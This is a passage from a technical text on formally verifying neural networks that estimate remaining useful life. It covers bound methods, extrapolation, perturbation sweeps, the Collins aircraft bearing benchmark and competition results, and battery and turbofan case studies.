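Linear bounds are exact while every unit is decided, which in this example means up to δ = 0.10. From there to 0.20, they give an upper bound on the deviation of 125δ − 2.5 hours. At δ = 0.15 this is 16.25 hours, which changes the result from "unknown" to "valid". At δ = 0.20 it is 22.5 hours, and the result stays "unknown". Intervals can therefore prove the property up to about δ = 0.133 and linear bounds up to 0.18, while the property holds up to 0.20. The gap is usually wider in real networks. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that complete verification can certify perturbations 1.5 to 5 times larger than linear methods can.

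A drop in the share of test points proven robust is therefore weak evidence that more of them fail. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for image classifiers that measures perturbation by the number of pixels allowed to change. The verifier proved robustness for 99.8% of the candidate instances at three pixels and 86.6% at five. Some of the remaining 13.4% may be robust images on which it ran out of time.

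Each test point has a largest δ at which the tool can prove the property and a smallest δ at which it can refute it. Between these two values the verdict is unknown. In the example, this range is 0.133 to 0.20 for intervals. The tool can prove the property for nearly every test point when δ is very small and refute it for nearly every one when δ is very large, but many verdicts are unknown in between. The share of unknowns can therefore rise and then fall as δ grows, even though the share of real failures only rises. If the search is poor at finding counterexamples, the share of unknowns may never fall.

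Organisers of verification competitions have used this band to find hard problems. If every image has the same perturbation size, some properties may be easy for every tool and others too hard for all of them. In one benchmark that Müller and colleagues describe, each image therefore had its own size, set using two searches. One looked for the largest size at which an attack found no counterexample, and the other for the smallest size at which a standard set of bounds failed to give a proof.

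Verifiers also tend to be slowest near the perturbation size at which the property stops holding, because the worst case there is so close to the limit that only very tight bounds can settle whether the property holds. Bosman and colleagues tested verification on three small digit classifiers at many perturbation sizes, with an hour for each run, and 474 of 798 runs timed out. They chose extra sizes near the transition and used a general-purpose solver, so the total is weak evidence about current verifiers. But many of the timeouts occurred where the verdict changed from proved to refuted.

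### Verdicts that appear to go backwards

A log might show "valid" at 0.05, "unknown" at 0.10 and "valid" again at 0.15. The proof at 0.15 also covers 0.10, so the network is not safer at the larger size. The tool failed to find a proof at 0.10 directly.

Time limits are one cause, since a different set of inputs can change the order in which the verifier splits the problem, and only some orders may finish in time. A random search can also find a violation at 0.10 and miss it at 0.15, because the same number of samples is spread over a larger set.

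The bounds themselves can be responsible as well. Interval bounds never get tighter when the input set grows, a property that Xie and Alanwar call inclusion monotone. Bounds from CROWN can. Suppose an indicator x falls as a part wears, and the estimate in hours is

f(x) = 30 + 200·ReLU(x − 0.8)

The recorded reading is 0.9, so the estimate is 50 hours, and it must not drop below 25. The tester clips x at 1, the top of its valid range. To set a lower line for an undecided ReLU, CROWN compares how far the unit's input can go above and below zero. It uses a slope of 1 if the input can go further above, and 0 if it can go further below.

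| δ | Range of x − 0.8 | Slope | Lower bound on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.20 | 1 | 20 hours, no proof |
| 0.35 | −0.25 to 0.20 | 0 | 30 hours, proof |

The true minimum is 30 hours in both cases. α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes, should find the better bound at 0.15 too, as would a tool that also checked the interval bound.

The remedy is to apply each result to other perturbation sizes before counting. For each test point, the engineer takes the largest δ with a proof and marks every smaller size valid, then takes the counterexample closest to the recorded window and marks every size from that distance upwards invalid. A counterexample found at δ = 0.25 may lie only 0.21 from the recorded window, in which case sizes from 0.21 to 0.25 are also invalid. Sizes between the valid and invalid ranges remain unknown.

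This also provides a check on the tool without extra work. A proof at 0.15 and a counterexample at 0.10 contradict each other. The verifier may have a bug, the two property files may differ, or rounding may have changed the result in a very close case.

### How fast the deviation grows

While the perturbed set stays within one linear piece of the network, the change in the estimate is a weighted sum of the changes in the readings. The worst case moves every reading by the full δ, each in the direction that adds to the total:

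D(δ) = δ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The weight wᵢ is the change in the estimate per unit change in input i. At the test point in the example, the weights are −25 and −75, so the deviation is 100δ hours. Doubling δ therefore doubles the deviation.

The formula also gives a larger deviation when the test perturbs more inputs: 25δ for x₁ alone, 75δ for x₂ alone, and 100δ for both together. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu use the term sensitivity for a test that perturbs a single input. They also describe an asymmetric version, with different limits for increases and decreases, which can reveal a bias in the network. One-input tests help find the readings that matter most, but they can make a model look much steadier than it is. If each of 120 inputs has a weight of 1 hour per unit, perturbing one of them by 0.1 moves the estimate by 6 minutes, while perturbing all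 of them by 0.1 can move it by 12 hours.

A large enough perturbation makes ReLU units switch, which changes the network's effective weights. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that only about 1% of units are undecided for the networks and perturbation sizes that researchers usually study.

Crossing into another piece can speed up or slow the growth. In the example, if only x₁ changes, lowering it raises the estimate by 25 hours per unit until x₁ reaches 0.6, where h₂ switches off and the rate doubles to 50. If both readings change, the largest possible rise slows from 100 hours per unit of δ to 50 once δ passes 0.20, because h₁ can now switch off. The largest possible fall keeps growing at 100, so the worst case at δ = 0.25 is an underestimate.

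The largest deviation grows far more abruptly in the one-input bearing network from the first section. At a reading of 0.49, doubling the perturbation from 0.01 to 0.02 extends the input range to include the top of the network's spike, which raises the largest deviation from 0.8 to 28.4 hours.

A Lipschitz constant limits the growth across all pieces at once. It is a number L for which

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

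holds for every pair of inputs, so that the deviation is never more than Lδ. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) notes that, for a ReLU network, the smallest such constant is the size of the steepest gradient found in any linear piece. When δ limits each reading separately, that size is the sum of the absolute weights. The two-indicator network has four pieces, with sums of 100, 100, 50 and 0 hours per unit, so L is 100. The resulting bound of 100δ proves the 20-hour property all the way up to δ = 0.20, which neither intervals nor a single pass of linear bounds managed.

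Unfortunately, a real network has far too many pieces to list. Jordan (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, uses mixed-integer programming to find the exact constant over a limited region for a network with one output. The same work shows that even approximating the constant is provably hard. Two cheaper methods give an upper limit:

- Multiplying a norm for each layer gives 2 × 75 = 150 in the example, no better than intervals.
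- *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) takes the worst possible weight for each input separately. When h₂ is undecided, x₁ has a weight of −25 or −50 and x₂ has −75 or −50, so the limit is 50 + 75 = 125. No single piece has both of these weights, but the result is still a valid bound, and it proves the property up to δ = 0.16.

A constant for the whole network can also be very pessimistic. The steepest part of the spike falls by 3,080 hours per unit, so the bound at δ = 0.01 is 30.8 hours everywhere, even at a reading of 0.20, where the estimate changes by only 0.8 hours. Computing the constant for the perturbed set alone is better.

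### Beyond the training data

Inside the training range, the recorded lives at least keep the estimates roughly right at the recorded windows, but outside it no data constrain them. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the general point that, for any finite range of training data, infinitely many processes agree as closely as one likes inside the range and differ arbitrarily outside it. In one of its examples, a sine wave and a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine wave is at 0 and the polynomial is at about 11.9. With data only from between −π and π, one could hardly tell which of the two to expect at 2π.

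Beyond its training range, a ReLU network tends to continue in a straight line. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes this to the lack of data there to make the network form further bends, so its outermost linear pieces extend indefinitely. Any ReLU network must become linear eventually, because it has finitely many pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied how soon this happens. They proved that for a very wide network with one hidden layer, the slope along any line out from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost linear immediately outside the training range.

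Linear extrapolation predicts bearing life poorly. By the formula L10 = (C/P)³, life is inversely proportional to the cube of the load. Suppose life is 100 hours at the highest load in the training data. At a load 30% higher, the formula gives about 46 hours, but a network that continued the slope from the edge of the training range would give 10. At 40% higher, the formula gives 36 hours and the network would give −20. These errors underestimate life, which is at least the safer direction. But if an indicator has little effect on life until it passes some level, and the training data stop just short of that level, the straight line will be nearly flat and the network will overestimate life.

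A straight line with nonzero slope eventually passes any limit, so without clipping, a large enough δ will push the deviation past almost any limit.

Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks can extrapolate correctly if the true relation is linear and the training data extend in every direction. Accuracy was much worse when one input had been constant in training, or when some inputs had taken only one sign. Prognostic data can easily lack this coverage. For example, a fleet may always fly at similar loads. The highest peak and the root mean square of a vibration also tend to rise together, so the records contain few windows with a high peak and a low root mean square. Perturbing the two independently creates such windows, so a test input can fall outside the training distribution even when every reading is within its valid range.

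Some networks level off instead. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation step, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread for each input, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, however extreme the input. In the paper's experiments, small networks without this step continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it flattened out. However, the bound may be far too wide for a maintenance requirement. The step also involves a division, so the network is no longer piecewise linear and the exact methods for ReLU networks don't directly apply.

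*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar tendency in image and text models with many inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards the best constant guess a model could make without seeing the input. For a model trained on squared error, this is the average of the training labels. Such drift could be dangerous in a bearing model. If the training labels average 150 hours, a faulty sensor on a bearing with 20 hours left could push the estimate up towards 150. The paper also reports exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are chosen to mislead the network. A verifier searches for inputs of this kind, so the tendency offers little reassurance about the worst case.

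### What "more likely" means

When engineers report that deviations become more likely as δ grows, they normally mean that a larger share of test points has at least one permitted window that breaks the limit. This share can differ greatly from the probability that noise will break the limit in service.

Suppose an estimate depends on 16 inputs, each with a weight of 1 hour per unit. The worst case is that all 16 readings are off by δ in the same direction, which moves the estimate by 16δ. Now let each reading have independent noise, spread uniformly between −δ and δ. The standard deviation of one reading is δ/√3, and that of the sum is

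√16 · δ/√3 ≈ 2.3δ

Most of the errors cancel, so even a deviation of 8δ, half the worst case, occurs only about once in three thousand windows. With n such inputs, the worst case is √(3n) times the standard deviation. This ratio grows as inputs are added, from about 7 for 16 inputs to about 19 for 120.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a similar result for linear classifiers, which tolerate random uniform noise roughly √d times larger than worst-case changes, where d is the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the comparison to curved classifiers and to a "semi-random" case between random noise and worst-case changes. A sensor fault may well also fall between these, since it can badly affect a few inputs and leave the others unchanged.

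However, independence is a strong assumption. If an amplifier fault shifts all 16 readings by the same random amount, the errors do not cancel, and the standard deviation rises from 2.3δ to 9.2δ. Anyone who dismisses a counterexample because errors would cancel needs evidence that the errors are independent.

The nested-set argument doesn't apply to probabilities either. At a reading of 0.50, the spiked bearing network changes its estimate by more than 10 hours only if noise moves the reading to between about 0.503 and 0.516. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 in either direction does this 32% of the time, but noise of up to 0.1 does it only 6% of the time because it spreads over a wider interval. The larger noise is therefore less likely to exceed the 10-hour limit at this test point, even though the worst case is the same.

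To obtain a probability, the engineer has to specify the noise distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output. Unlike estimates from samples, these bounds are guaranteed to hold for the chosen distribution, but the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula. On a version of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

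### Finding the largest tolerated perturbation

A sweep over five sizes leaves gaps between them. Bisection narrows the gap that matters, by looking for the largest δ with a proof and the smallest δ with a counterexample. Elsaleh and colleagues give a procedure that works for a limit on deviation as well as for a change of class:

1. Start with one size at which the property is proven and a larger one at which it is refuted.
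2. Run the verifier at the midpoint.
3. If it finds a proof, raise the proven size to the midpoint. If it finds a counterexample, lower the refuted size to the counterexample's distance from the recorded window.
4. Repeat until the two sizes are close enough or the time runs out.

If the verifier times out, neither size changes, because a timeout is not evidence either way. The procedure then tries a point a quarter of the way up the gap between the two sizes, then three quarters, then an eighth and seven eighths. It moves towards the ends of the gap because an answer is usually easier to get there.

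If no refuted perturbation size is known at the start, *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) doubles the size after each successful proof. Once a size fails, it tries the average of that size and the largest proven one.

The sweep above gives a starting gap of 0.10 to 0.25 for the 20-hour limit. With intervals and a search for counterexamples, bisection continues like this:

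| δ tested | Result | Largest proven δ | Smallest refuted δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | unknown | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 0.1375 | unknown | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 0.2125 | counterexample | 0.100 | 0.2125 |
| 0.156 | unknown | 0.100 | 0.2125 |
| 0.128 | proof | 0.128 | 0.2125 |

Further runs move the two numbers toward 0.133 and 0.20, but the gap between them can't shrink further because intervals can't prove anything between those values. A complete verifier with the same starting sizes would reach 0.194 and 0.203 after four runs.

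Verification of large networks often runs out of time before the gap closes. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to find the tolerated perturbation to within 0.001 for 1,000 images of digits, but the ordinary procedure finished for only 160. They then reused the verifier's results from larger perturbations. If no input in a large set can produce a combination of unit states, no input in a smaller set inside it can either, so the verifier can skip that combination. This raised the number finished to 185 and cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. Bosman and colleagues saved more time by restarting a general solver from an earlier run. When robustness was provable at both perturbation sizes, the restarted run took up to 97% less time on average, although their baseline was a slower tool.

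When each input needs its own δᵢ, the engineer can choose a basic amount dᵢ for each, such as the noise given on the sensor's data sheet, set δᵢ = t·dᵢ, and bisect on the multiplier t. If t = 3 is proven, the estimate stays within its limit at that test point for up to three times the specified noise. Cheng and colleagues describe such a tolerated perturbation as a formal interface between sensors and network, because sensor designers can use it to see how much error the network tolerates. Their definition covers all inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, while a result from bisection holds only at the test point used.

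Running bisection at every test point also replaces the fixed sweep. For any δ, the true failure rate is at least the share of test points with a counterexample at size δ or smaller, and at most the share with no proof of robustness at size δ or larger. Neither share can fall as δ grows, so plotting them avoids the dips that separate runs can produce.

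## Case study: an aircraft bearing-life estimator

In 2023 Collins Aerospace applied formal verification to a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The company worked with EASA on one study, ForMuLA, and presented another at a conference the same year. It also released three such networks as a public benchmark. Competing verifiers have since proved or disproved every property in the benchmark.

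### The estimator, its data and its requirements

The estimator is a convolutional network with one output, the bearing's RUL. Kaulen and colleagues describe the training data for the benchmark networks as time series of mechanical components degrading during flight. The conference paper *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* thanks Eric DeWind and David Larsen for the bearing data that the Collins team used for both training and testing. The team checked the network around points taken from the test records. The experiments can therefore show how a disturbance affects the estimate for the kind of bearing the network was trained on, but they provide little evidence about a bearing of another make.

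Kirov and Rollini call stability and monotonicity non-functional requirements. A functional requirement might specify how close the estimate must be to the true remaining life, whereas these two specify how the estimate may respond when the inputs change. The Collins team encoded both as linear constraints.

The paper's abstract describes the verifier only as state of the art, and the paper cites both NNV and Marabou. The team used the two-step method, proving as many properties as possible from output bounds and then running simulations to look for counterexamples to the rest.

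### Stability and robustness in the 2023 studies

Cofer lists stability, robustness and monotonicity as separate items in ForMuLA's demonstration. The demonstration also included statistical checks of data quality and an assessment of how the tools scaled to larger problems.

EASA concludes that formal methods can assess both stability and robustness, and that the project provided concrete evidence of this. The conference paper concludes that its numerical results confirm "the applicability of the approach". Both conclusions are about the method rather than the network's robustness. If a verifier proved 40 of 100 properties and refuted the other 60, the method would still be applicable, but the network would probably need retraining.

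EASA's summary and the paper's abstract give no perturbation sizes, allowed deviations or verdict counts, so they don't show how stable the bearing network was or how much worse it became once readings left their valid range. The benchmark has more detailed public figures, but they come from different tests and can't replace the original results.

### The public benchmark

The benchmark, Collins-RUL-CNN, contains three networks with between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and between 400 and 800 inputs. For example, a window of 20 indicators over 20 time steps would have 400 inputs, and one with 40 steps would have 800. A longer window adds no weights to a convolutional layer, because the layer applies the same filters at every position, but it usually adds many to the first fully connected layer, which takes input from every position.

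All three networks use only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU units. The competition's overview also mentions dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some units. Dropout is normally inactive once training ends, so the networks are still piecewise linear and the exact verification methods for ReLU networks apply.

Kaulen and colleagues reproduce Collins's description of the three kinds of property:

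| Property | Permitted inputs | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 inputs vary around a test point | Perturbations of 5% to 40% |
| Monotonicity | Inputs shift in one direction from a test point | Shifts of 5% to 20% |
| If-then | Inputs lie within specified ranges | Several properties with ranges of different widths |

A script picks the test points at random from the test data, so changing its random seed produces a new set of properties. The if-then properties have no test point, and wider input ranges generally make them harder to verify.

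The robustness tests vary at most 16 of the 400 inputs, so a proof covers a few isolated bad readings but not faults that corrupt more than 16. In a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, one lost transmission would spoil a whole column of 20 readings. A loose accelerometer that feeds six indicators would corrupt 18 readings after three time steps, and electrical noise would disturb all 400.

The monotonic shifts can also produce unrealistic windows. Suppose an indicator rises with wear and its last three readings are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45. A test that lets each reading rise separately by up to 20% includes the window 0.48, 0.42, 0.45, which no longer rises steadily even though no reading is lower than the original. Such a counterexample might not correspond to any real pattern of wear.

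### Whether the perturbations leave the valid range

Kaulen and colleagues do not specify whether the percentages refer to the recorded value, the width of the valid range or some other amount. Nor do they specify whether any of the perturbed sets extend past the valid range. The answer to the second question depends partly on the first. For an input with a valid range from 0 to 1, a perturbation crosses a limit in the following cases:

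| Perturbation | If it is a share of the value | If it is a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reading above 0.95 | Reading below 0.05 or above 0.95 |
| 20% | Reading above 0.83 | Reading below 0.20 or above 0.80 |
| 40% | Reading above 0.71 | Reading below 0.40 or above 0.60 |

Under the first interpretation, a 40% perturbation could never take a reading below the lower limit of the valid range, and it would rarely take the low vibration readings of a healthy bearing above the upper limit. Under the second, it would take every reading outside the middle fifth of the range beyond one of the limits.

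The number of perturbed inputs matters as well, because the whole set leaves the valid range if even one input does. As a rough illustration, suppose readings are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the percentage refers to the value. The chance that at least one input crosses its upper limit is then:

| Perturbation | 2 inputs | 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 54% |
| 40% | 49% | 99.5% |

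If inputs are independent and evenly spread, a test that perturbs 16 of them by 5% is more likely to leave the valid range than one that perturbs two by 40%. Real indicators are neither, so the actual probabilities will differ, but the percentage alone is still not enough to tell whether a test stays inside the range.

The property names are a weak clue to whether the tests were meant to use abnormal inputs. Kirov and Rollini describe the benchmark's properties as stability and monotonicity, while the competition lists robustness in place of stability. If "stability" has its aviation meaning, the tests disturb normal inputs and were not designed specifically to probe abnormal ones. Some tests could still cross a limit by accident, and a 40% change is large for a stability test.

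The public package should show what the percentages refer to. Kirov and Rollini say it includes example property files, test data and the procedures for generating properties. In a robustness property, the perturbed inputs are those whose lower and upper limits differ, and δ is half the difference between those limits. If δ is the same fraction of the recorded value for every perturbed input, the percentage refers to that value. If δ for a given input is the same at different test points with the same percentage, the percentage refers to a fixed amount, such as the width of the input's range.

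Checking the valid range also requires Collins's limits for each indicator. The lowest and highest values in the test data are a poor substitute, because the estimator may have to handle values outside that recorded range. If the engineer has to use the recorded range anyway, they should describe the result as "outside the recorded data".

### Results from the verification competitions

The 2025 competition used 62 properties from the benchmark. Six of the seven tools settled all of them, proving 39 and refuting 23:

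| Tool | Proved or reported as holding | Refuted | Left open | Seconds per answer | Start-up time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 39 | 23 | 0 | 1.4–1.8 | 0.9 |
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 23 | 0 | 6–7 | 6.0 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 23 | 0 | 6–7 | 6.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 39 | 23 | 0 | 6–27 | 5.9 |
| CORA | 39 | 23 | 0 | 13–16 | 10.9 |
| NNV | 39 | 23 | 0 | 15–19 | 14.2 |
| SobolBox | 19 | 15 | 28 | 46–597 | 2.7 |

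Starting the programs took up much of the running time. Apart from startup, nnenum needed less than a second per property, without a graphics processor. SobolBox relies on sampling, so its 19 reports that a property holds are not proofs. All 19 were correct here, but SobolBox left 28 properties undecided and took almost ten minutes to reach one of its answers.

NeuralSAT finished 23 properties in 6.3 to 6.4 seconds and the other 39 in 9.5 to 26.7 seconds. These counts match the numbers of properties refuted and proved. Excluding start-up time, it apparently found each counterexample in about half a second. The violations in these networks therefore don't seem to be confined to narrow regions that a good search would struggle to find. A team with a similar model could learn a lot from a quick search for counterexamples before attempting any proofs.

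Allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for rounding did not change any tool's score on the Collins properties either, and no tool had any errors.

Participation has also widened. Eight tools competed in 2024, and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the Collins networks among the entries for Marabou, CORA and nnenum, but not for NeVer2, which supported only feed-forward networks with ReLU layers. In 2025 all seven tools entered the Collins benchmark.

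The benchmark is now too easy to separate the leading tools. Brix and colleagues report that the 2024 competition gave no bonus for speed, and the 2025 rules were the same. A tool that settles every instance therefore gets 620 points whether it takes two seconds or twenty. The leading tools' results are encouraging for anyone who wants to verify a model of similar size, but they are weaker evidence of how the tools would perform on a harder prognostic model.

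The 2025 results suggest that a bearing network would be harder to verify if the test covered a larger part of the input space or perturbed more inputs. The collision-avoidance networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark have only 13,000 parameters and five inputs, but NNV settled just 110 of their 186 properties, which cover larger parts of the input space instead of small disturbances around recorded points. α,β-CROWN did not settle 71 of 200 properties for two image classifiers with 3,072 inputs and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Perturbing all 800 inputs may therefore make a bearing network much harder to verify, even though the network stays the same size.

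Another Collins benchmark in the competition uses a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. In 2025 α,β-CROWN and PyRAT refuted all six of its properties. Since none of the six was true, the result doesn't show whether either tool could prove a true property of a network that large. EASA's 2023 conclusion that models with many inputs need further research is still reasonable, although the bearing benchmark is no longer very difficult.

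### Do larger perturbations explain the failures?

We can't confirm from the 23 counterexamples that failures become more common as perturbations grow, because the competition's total combines robustness, monotonicity and if-then properties. Sorting the robustness properties by perturbation size would help only if each size used the same test points and the same perturbed inputs.

If the team tests different random points at each disturbance size, chance can hide the trend. Suppose the true failure rate is 20% at one size and 30% at a larger one, and the team tests ten new points at each. About 22% of the time, the larger size will show fewer failures, and the team might conclude that its network tolerates large disturbances better than small ones.

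Even a clear trend would have more than one possible cause. The obvious suspicion is that large perturbations push readings outside the training data, where the network has to extrapolate. But suppose the network is exactly linear and every input has the same effect, 10 hours per unit. The largest deviation is then 10 hours times the number of perturbed inputs times δ:

- With 2 inputs and δ = 0.05, it is 1 hour.
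- With 16 inputs and δ = 0.40, it is 64 hours.

The deviation is 64 times larger at the largest setting than at the smallest, even if the straight line is correct far beyond the training data. Failures would therefore become more common even when the network extrapolates correctly.

Some failures could come from correct behaviour. For example, suppose a bearing's true remaining life is 100 − 80x hours, where x is a vibration indicator, and a network has learned this relation perfectly. At x = 0.50, a 40% change in x moves the estimate by 16 hours, so the network fails a 10-hour limit, as it would for any change above 25%. The failure matters if a faulty sensor caused the change, because the bearing itself has not changed. But if real wear caused it, the estimate should move, and a network that passed would be ignoring useful information.

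An engineer could test the extrapolation explanation by verifying each property with and without clipping the perturbed set to the valid range. Properties that fail only without clipping would support the explanation. The engineer should also compare the deviation outside the range with the change expected from the slope inside it. If the two agree, the deviation comes from the network's normal sensitivity to a larger perturbation.

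This comparison would take less than six hours on one machine, assuming 20 seconds a run. Testing 100 points at five sizes, with and without clipping, would require 1,000 runs, and most tools returned a result for each of the 2025 properties within 20 seconds, including start-up time.

### Limits of the case

The public package includes trained networks and test data, but Kirov and Rollini do not list the training data among its contents. Outsiders can rerun a proof or check a counterexample, but they would struggle to tell whether a failure comes from a gap in the training data or whether retraining with more records would fix it. All three networks also learned from the same dataset, so similar behavior among them is weaker evidence than agreement between models of three different components would be.

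Bearings suit this kind of verification fairly well because vibration indicators have known physical meanings, and many are expected to change in a particular direction as the bearing wears. A battery or an electronic component may have no single indicator so clearly related to wear, which would make monotonicity requirements harder to justify. The verification tools would still work, but the engineer would find it harder to decide which properties to verify.

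The random choice of test points is another weakness. If the records follow bearings evenly from new to failure, only about three of 62 random points will fall in the last 5% of life, where an overestimate is most dangerous, and there is a 4% chance that none will. This hardly matters for the benchmark, which is meant to compare verifiers, but a safety assessment should choose its points more deliberately.

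The conference paper's guarantees are also local, although the team calls its test points a representative set. In a talk published by MathWorks, Collins presents a different method for networks with few inputs. It divides the whole input space into regions, at several resolutions, and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. The bearing estimator has far too many inputs for this method to apply directly. The benchmark's if-then properties are a partial remedy, since they cover ranges of inputs without depending on a recorded point.

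The estimator in ForMuLA supports maintenance on the ground, where a crew can inspect a bearing before acting on a doubtful estimate. Kaulen and colleagues mention that an RUL estimator could also inform pilots about component health during flight. A pilot has less time and cannot inspect the bearing, so the same error could have more serious consequences. Cofer's outline of the certification process treats robustness on the target hardware as a separate step, after verification of the trained model. An airborne version would need evidence from that step even if every property of the trained network were proved.

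## Case studies: engines, batteries, aircraft structures and satellites

Researchers have also verified networks for several other components, but most of these networks estimate something other than remaining life. They are still useful to compare with the bearing estimator because several of the studies report results for each perturbation size.

### Battery charge and engine life under sensor noise

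Pal and colleagues verified two convolutional networks using star sets, which carry a whole region of inputs through a network at once. One network estimates a lithium-ion battery's state of charge, the charge left as a share of capacity, from five inputs such as voltage, current and temperature. The other estimates the RUL of a turbofan engine from 17 settings and sensor readings. The battery data come from tests on a real cell, and the engine data come from C-MAPSS, a widely used simulation of jet engines wearing out.

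For each network, the team took 100 consecutive windows of 30 time steps and calculated the range of possible estimates under noise. Their four noise patterns disturb very different numbers of inputs:

| Noise pattern | Battery inputs disturbed | Engine inputs disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, last time step | 1 | 1 |
| One feature, all time steps | 30 | 30 |
| All features, last time step | 5 | 17 |
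| All features, all time steps | 150 | 510 |

In the experiments, δ is a percentage of a feature's mean, so a reading near zero receives as much noise as a large reading of that feature. The team standardised the engine features to a mean of zero, so if they calculated δ after this step, the noise on the engine inputs was tiny.

The paper scores the results in two ways. Percentage sample robustness (PR) is the share of time steps at which the whole calculated range lies within the allowed limits. Percentage overlap robustness (POR) is the share of the calculated range that lies within the limits, averaged over all time steps, so steps with partial overlap also count.

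If the limits are 50 to 70 hours and the calculated range is 49 to 71 hours at every step, POR is 91%, because 20 of the range's 22 hours fall within the limits. PR is 0%, because the range extends past both limits every time. A team that published only POR could therefore describe this network as 91% robust without having proved the property at any step.

POR also hides the size of the error. Against the same limits, a range of 69 to 71 hours and a range of 50 to 90 hours both score 50%, but one overshoots by an hour and the other by twenty. Nor is POR the probability of an acceptable estimate, since noise need not spread the estimates evenly over the range. Pal and colleagues recommend PR for applications that need a conservative measure, which probably includes most maintenance decisions. (Their own five-step illustration has a POR of 80%. It gives the PR as 60%, but only two of the five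 steps pass, so the PR should be 40%.)

### Results for the battery

The battery's limits are 5% on either side of the actual charge. With noise in one feature, the method proved that the estimate stayed within these limits at all 100 steps, for every noise level up to 10%. This took about 0.7 seconds on average when the noise affected only the last time step and 21 seconds when it affected all 30. The team picked the feature at random, so the results may not hold for noise in a more influential input.

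Noise in all five features had a much larger effect:

| Noise | PR | POR | Seconds, last step only | Seconds, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 0.77 | 36 |
| 2.5% | 0% | 73.87% | 0.83 | 59 |
| 5% | 0% | 35.95% | 0.90 | 92 |

The POR column suggests a steadier change than the PR column, where the network appears to break down suddenly somewhere above 1% noise. When the calculated range contains the allowed one, the overlap share is the allowed width divided by the calculated width. The calculated range was therefore about 1.35 times as wide as the allowed range at 2.5% noise and 2.8 times as wide at 5%. Its width roughly doubled when the noise doubled, as it would in a nearly linear network. At that rate, the two widths would be equal at about 1.8% noise. All the steps probably cross their limits near that level, which the experiment could not show because it tested no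 noise level between 1% and 2.5%.

Most of the 100 results behind a PR of 0% are "unknown" rather than proven violations, because the approximate star method only computes bounds. The paper nevertheless calls these steps non-robust. The nearly linear growth suggests that the bounds were fairly tight, so many of the unknown results are probably real violations. Running the network on a few extreme windows would settle many of them.

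PR and POR were identical whether the noise affected the last time step or all thirty. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last step has the most influence on the output. Because POR matched to two decimals, the other 29 steps must have had almost no influence. For a network like this one, an engineer could test the last step first and get nearly the same information in under a second.

### Results for the engine

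The engine network had to stay within 10 cycles of the actual RUL. The paper's text gives the noise levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, but its results table lists 1%, 2.5% and 5%, so the true sizes are uncertain. PR was low throughout:

| Noise level | One feature, last step | One feature, all steps | All features, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Middle | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Highest | 13% | 8% | 13% |
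| Average seconds | 1.1–1.3 | 33–108 | 10–11 |

Most of these failures have little to do with noise. For both patterns that disturb only the last step, POR was also 13%. Since 13 of the 100 steps passed completely, the other 87 must have contributed nothing, so their calculated ranges lay entirely outside the limits. Each range includes the estimate without noise, which means the network was already wrong by more than 10 cycles at those 87 steps. The paper acknowledges that the network did not follow the actual RUL well.

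The team centred the limits on the actual RUL, so the score mostly reflects accuracy. If they had used the network's own estimates, the same calculations might have shown a fairly stable network that was usually wrong. Noise has a visible effect only in the middle column, where 5 of the 13 accurate steps could no longer be verified as the noise increased. Earlier readings do seem to matter in this network.

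The team left out the case where noise affects every feature at every time step because the calculation was too demanding, and argued that such noise is unlikely to last long in industry. All the engine results come from a single engine, so they give little evidence of how the network would behave on others.

Pal and colleagues also fitted a straight line to successive bounds to check that the estimated RUL falls over time. However, the line can slope downward even if the estimate sometimes rises. For example, the estimates 50, 40, 45 and 30 have a downward-sloping line of best fit, but the third is higher than the second.

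### Stress in aircraft parts

Maintenance programmes for aircraft structures are often based on the worst case and on the assumption that every aircraft in a fleet has had a similar history. Calculating fatigue separately for each aircraft would avoid unnecessary maintenance, but the engineering simulations may be too slow for routine use. Ducoffe and colleagues verified Airbus prototypes of surrogate networks trained to approximate these simulations. Each network takes 216 loads as input and estimates 81 stresses. It has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units and about 77,000 parameters, slightly more than the smallest Collins bearing network.

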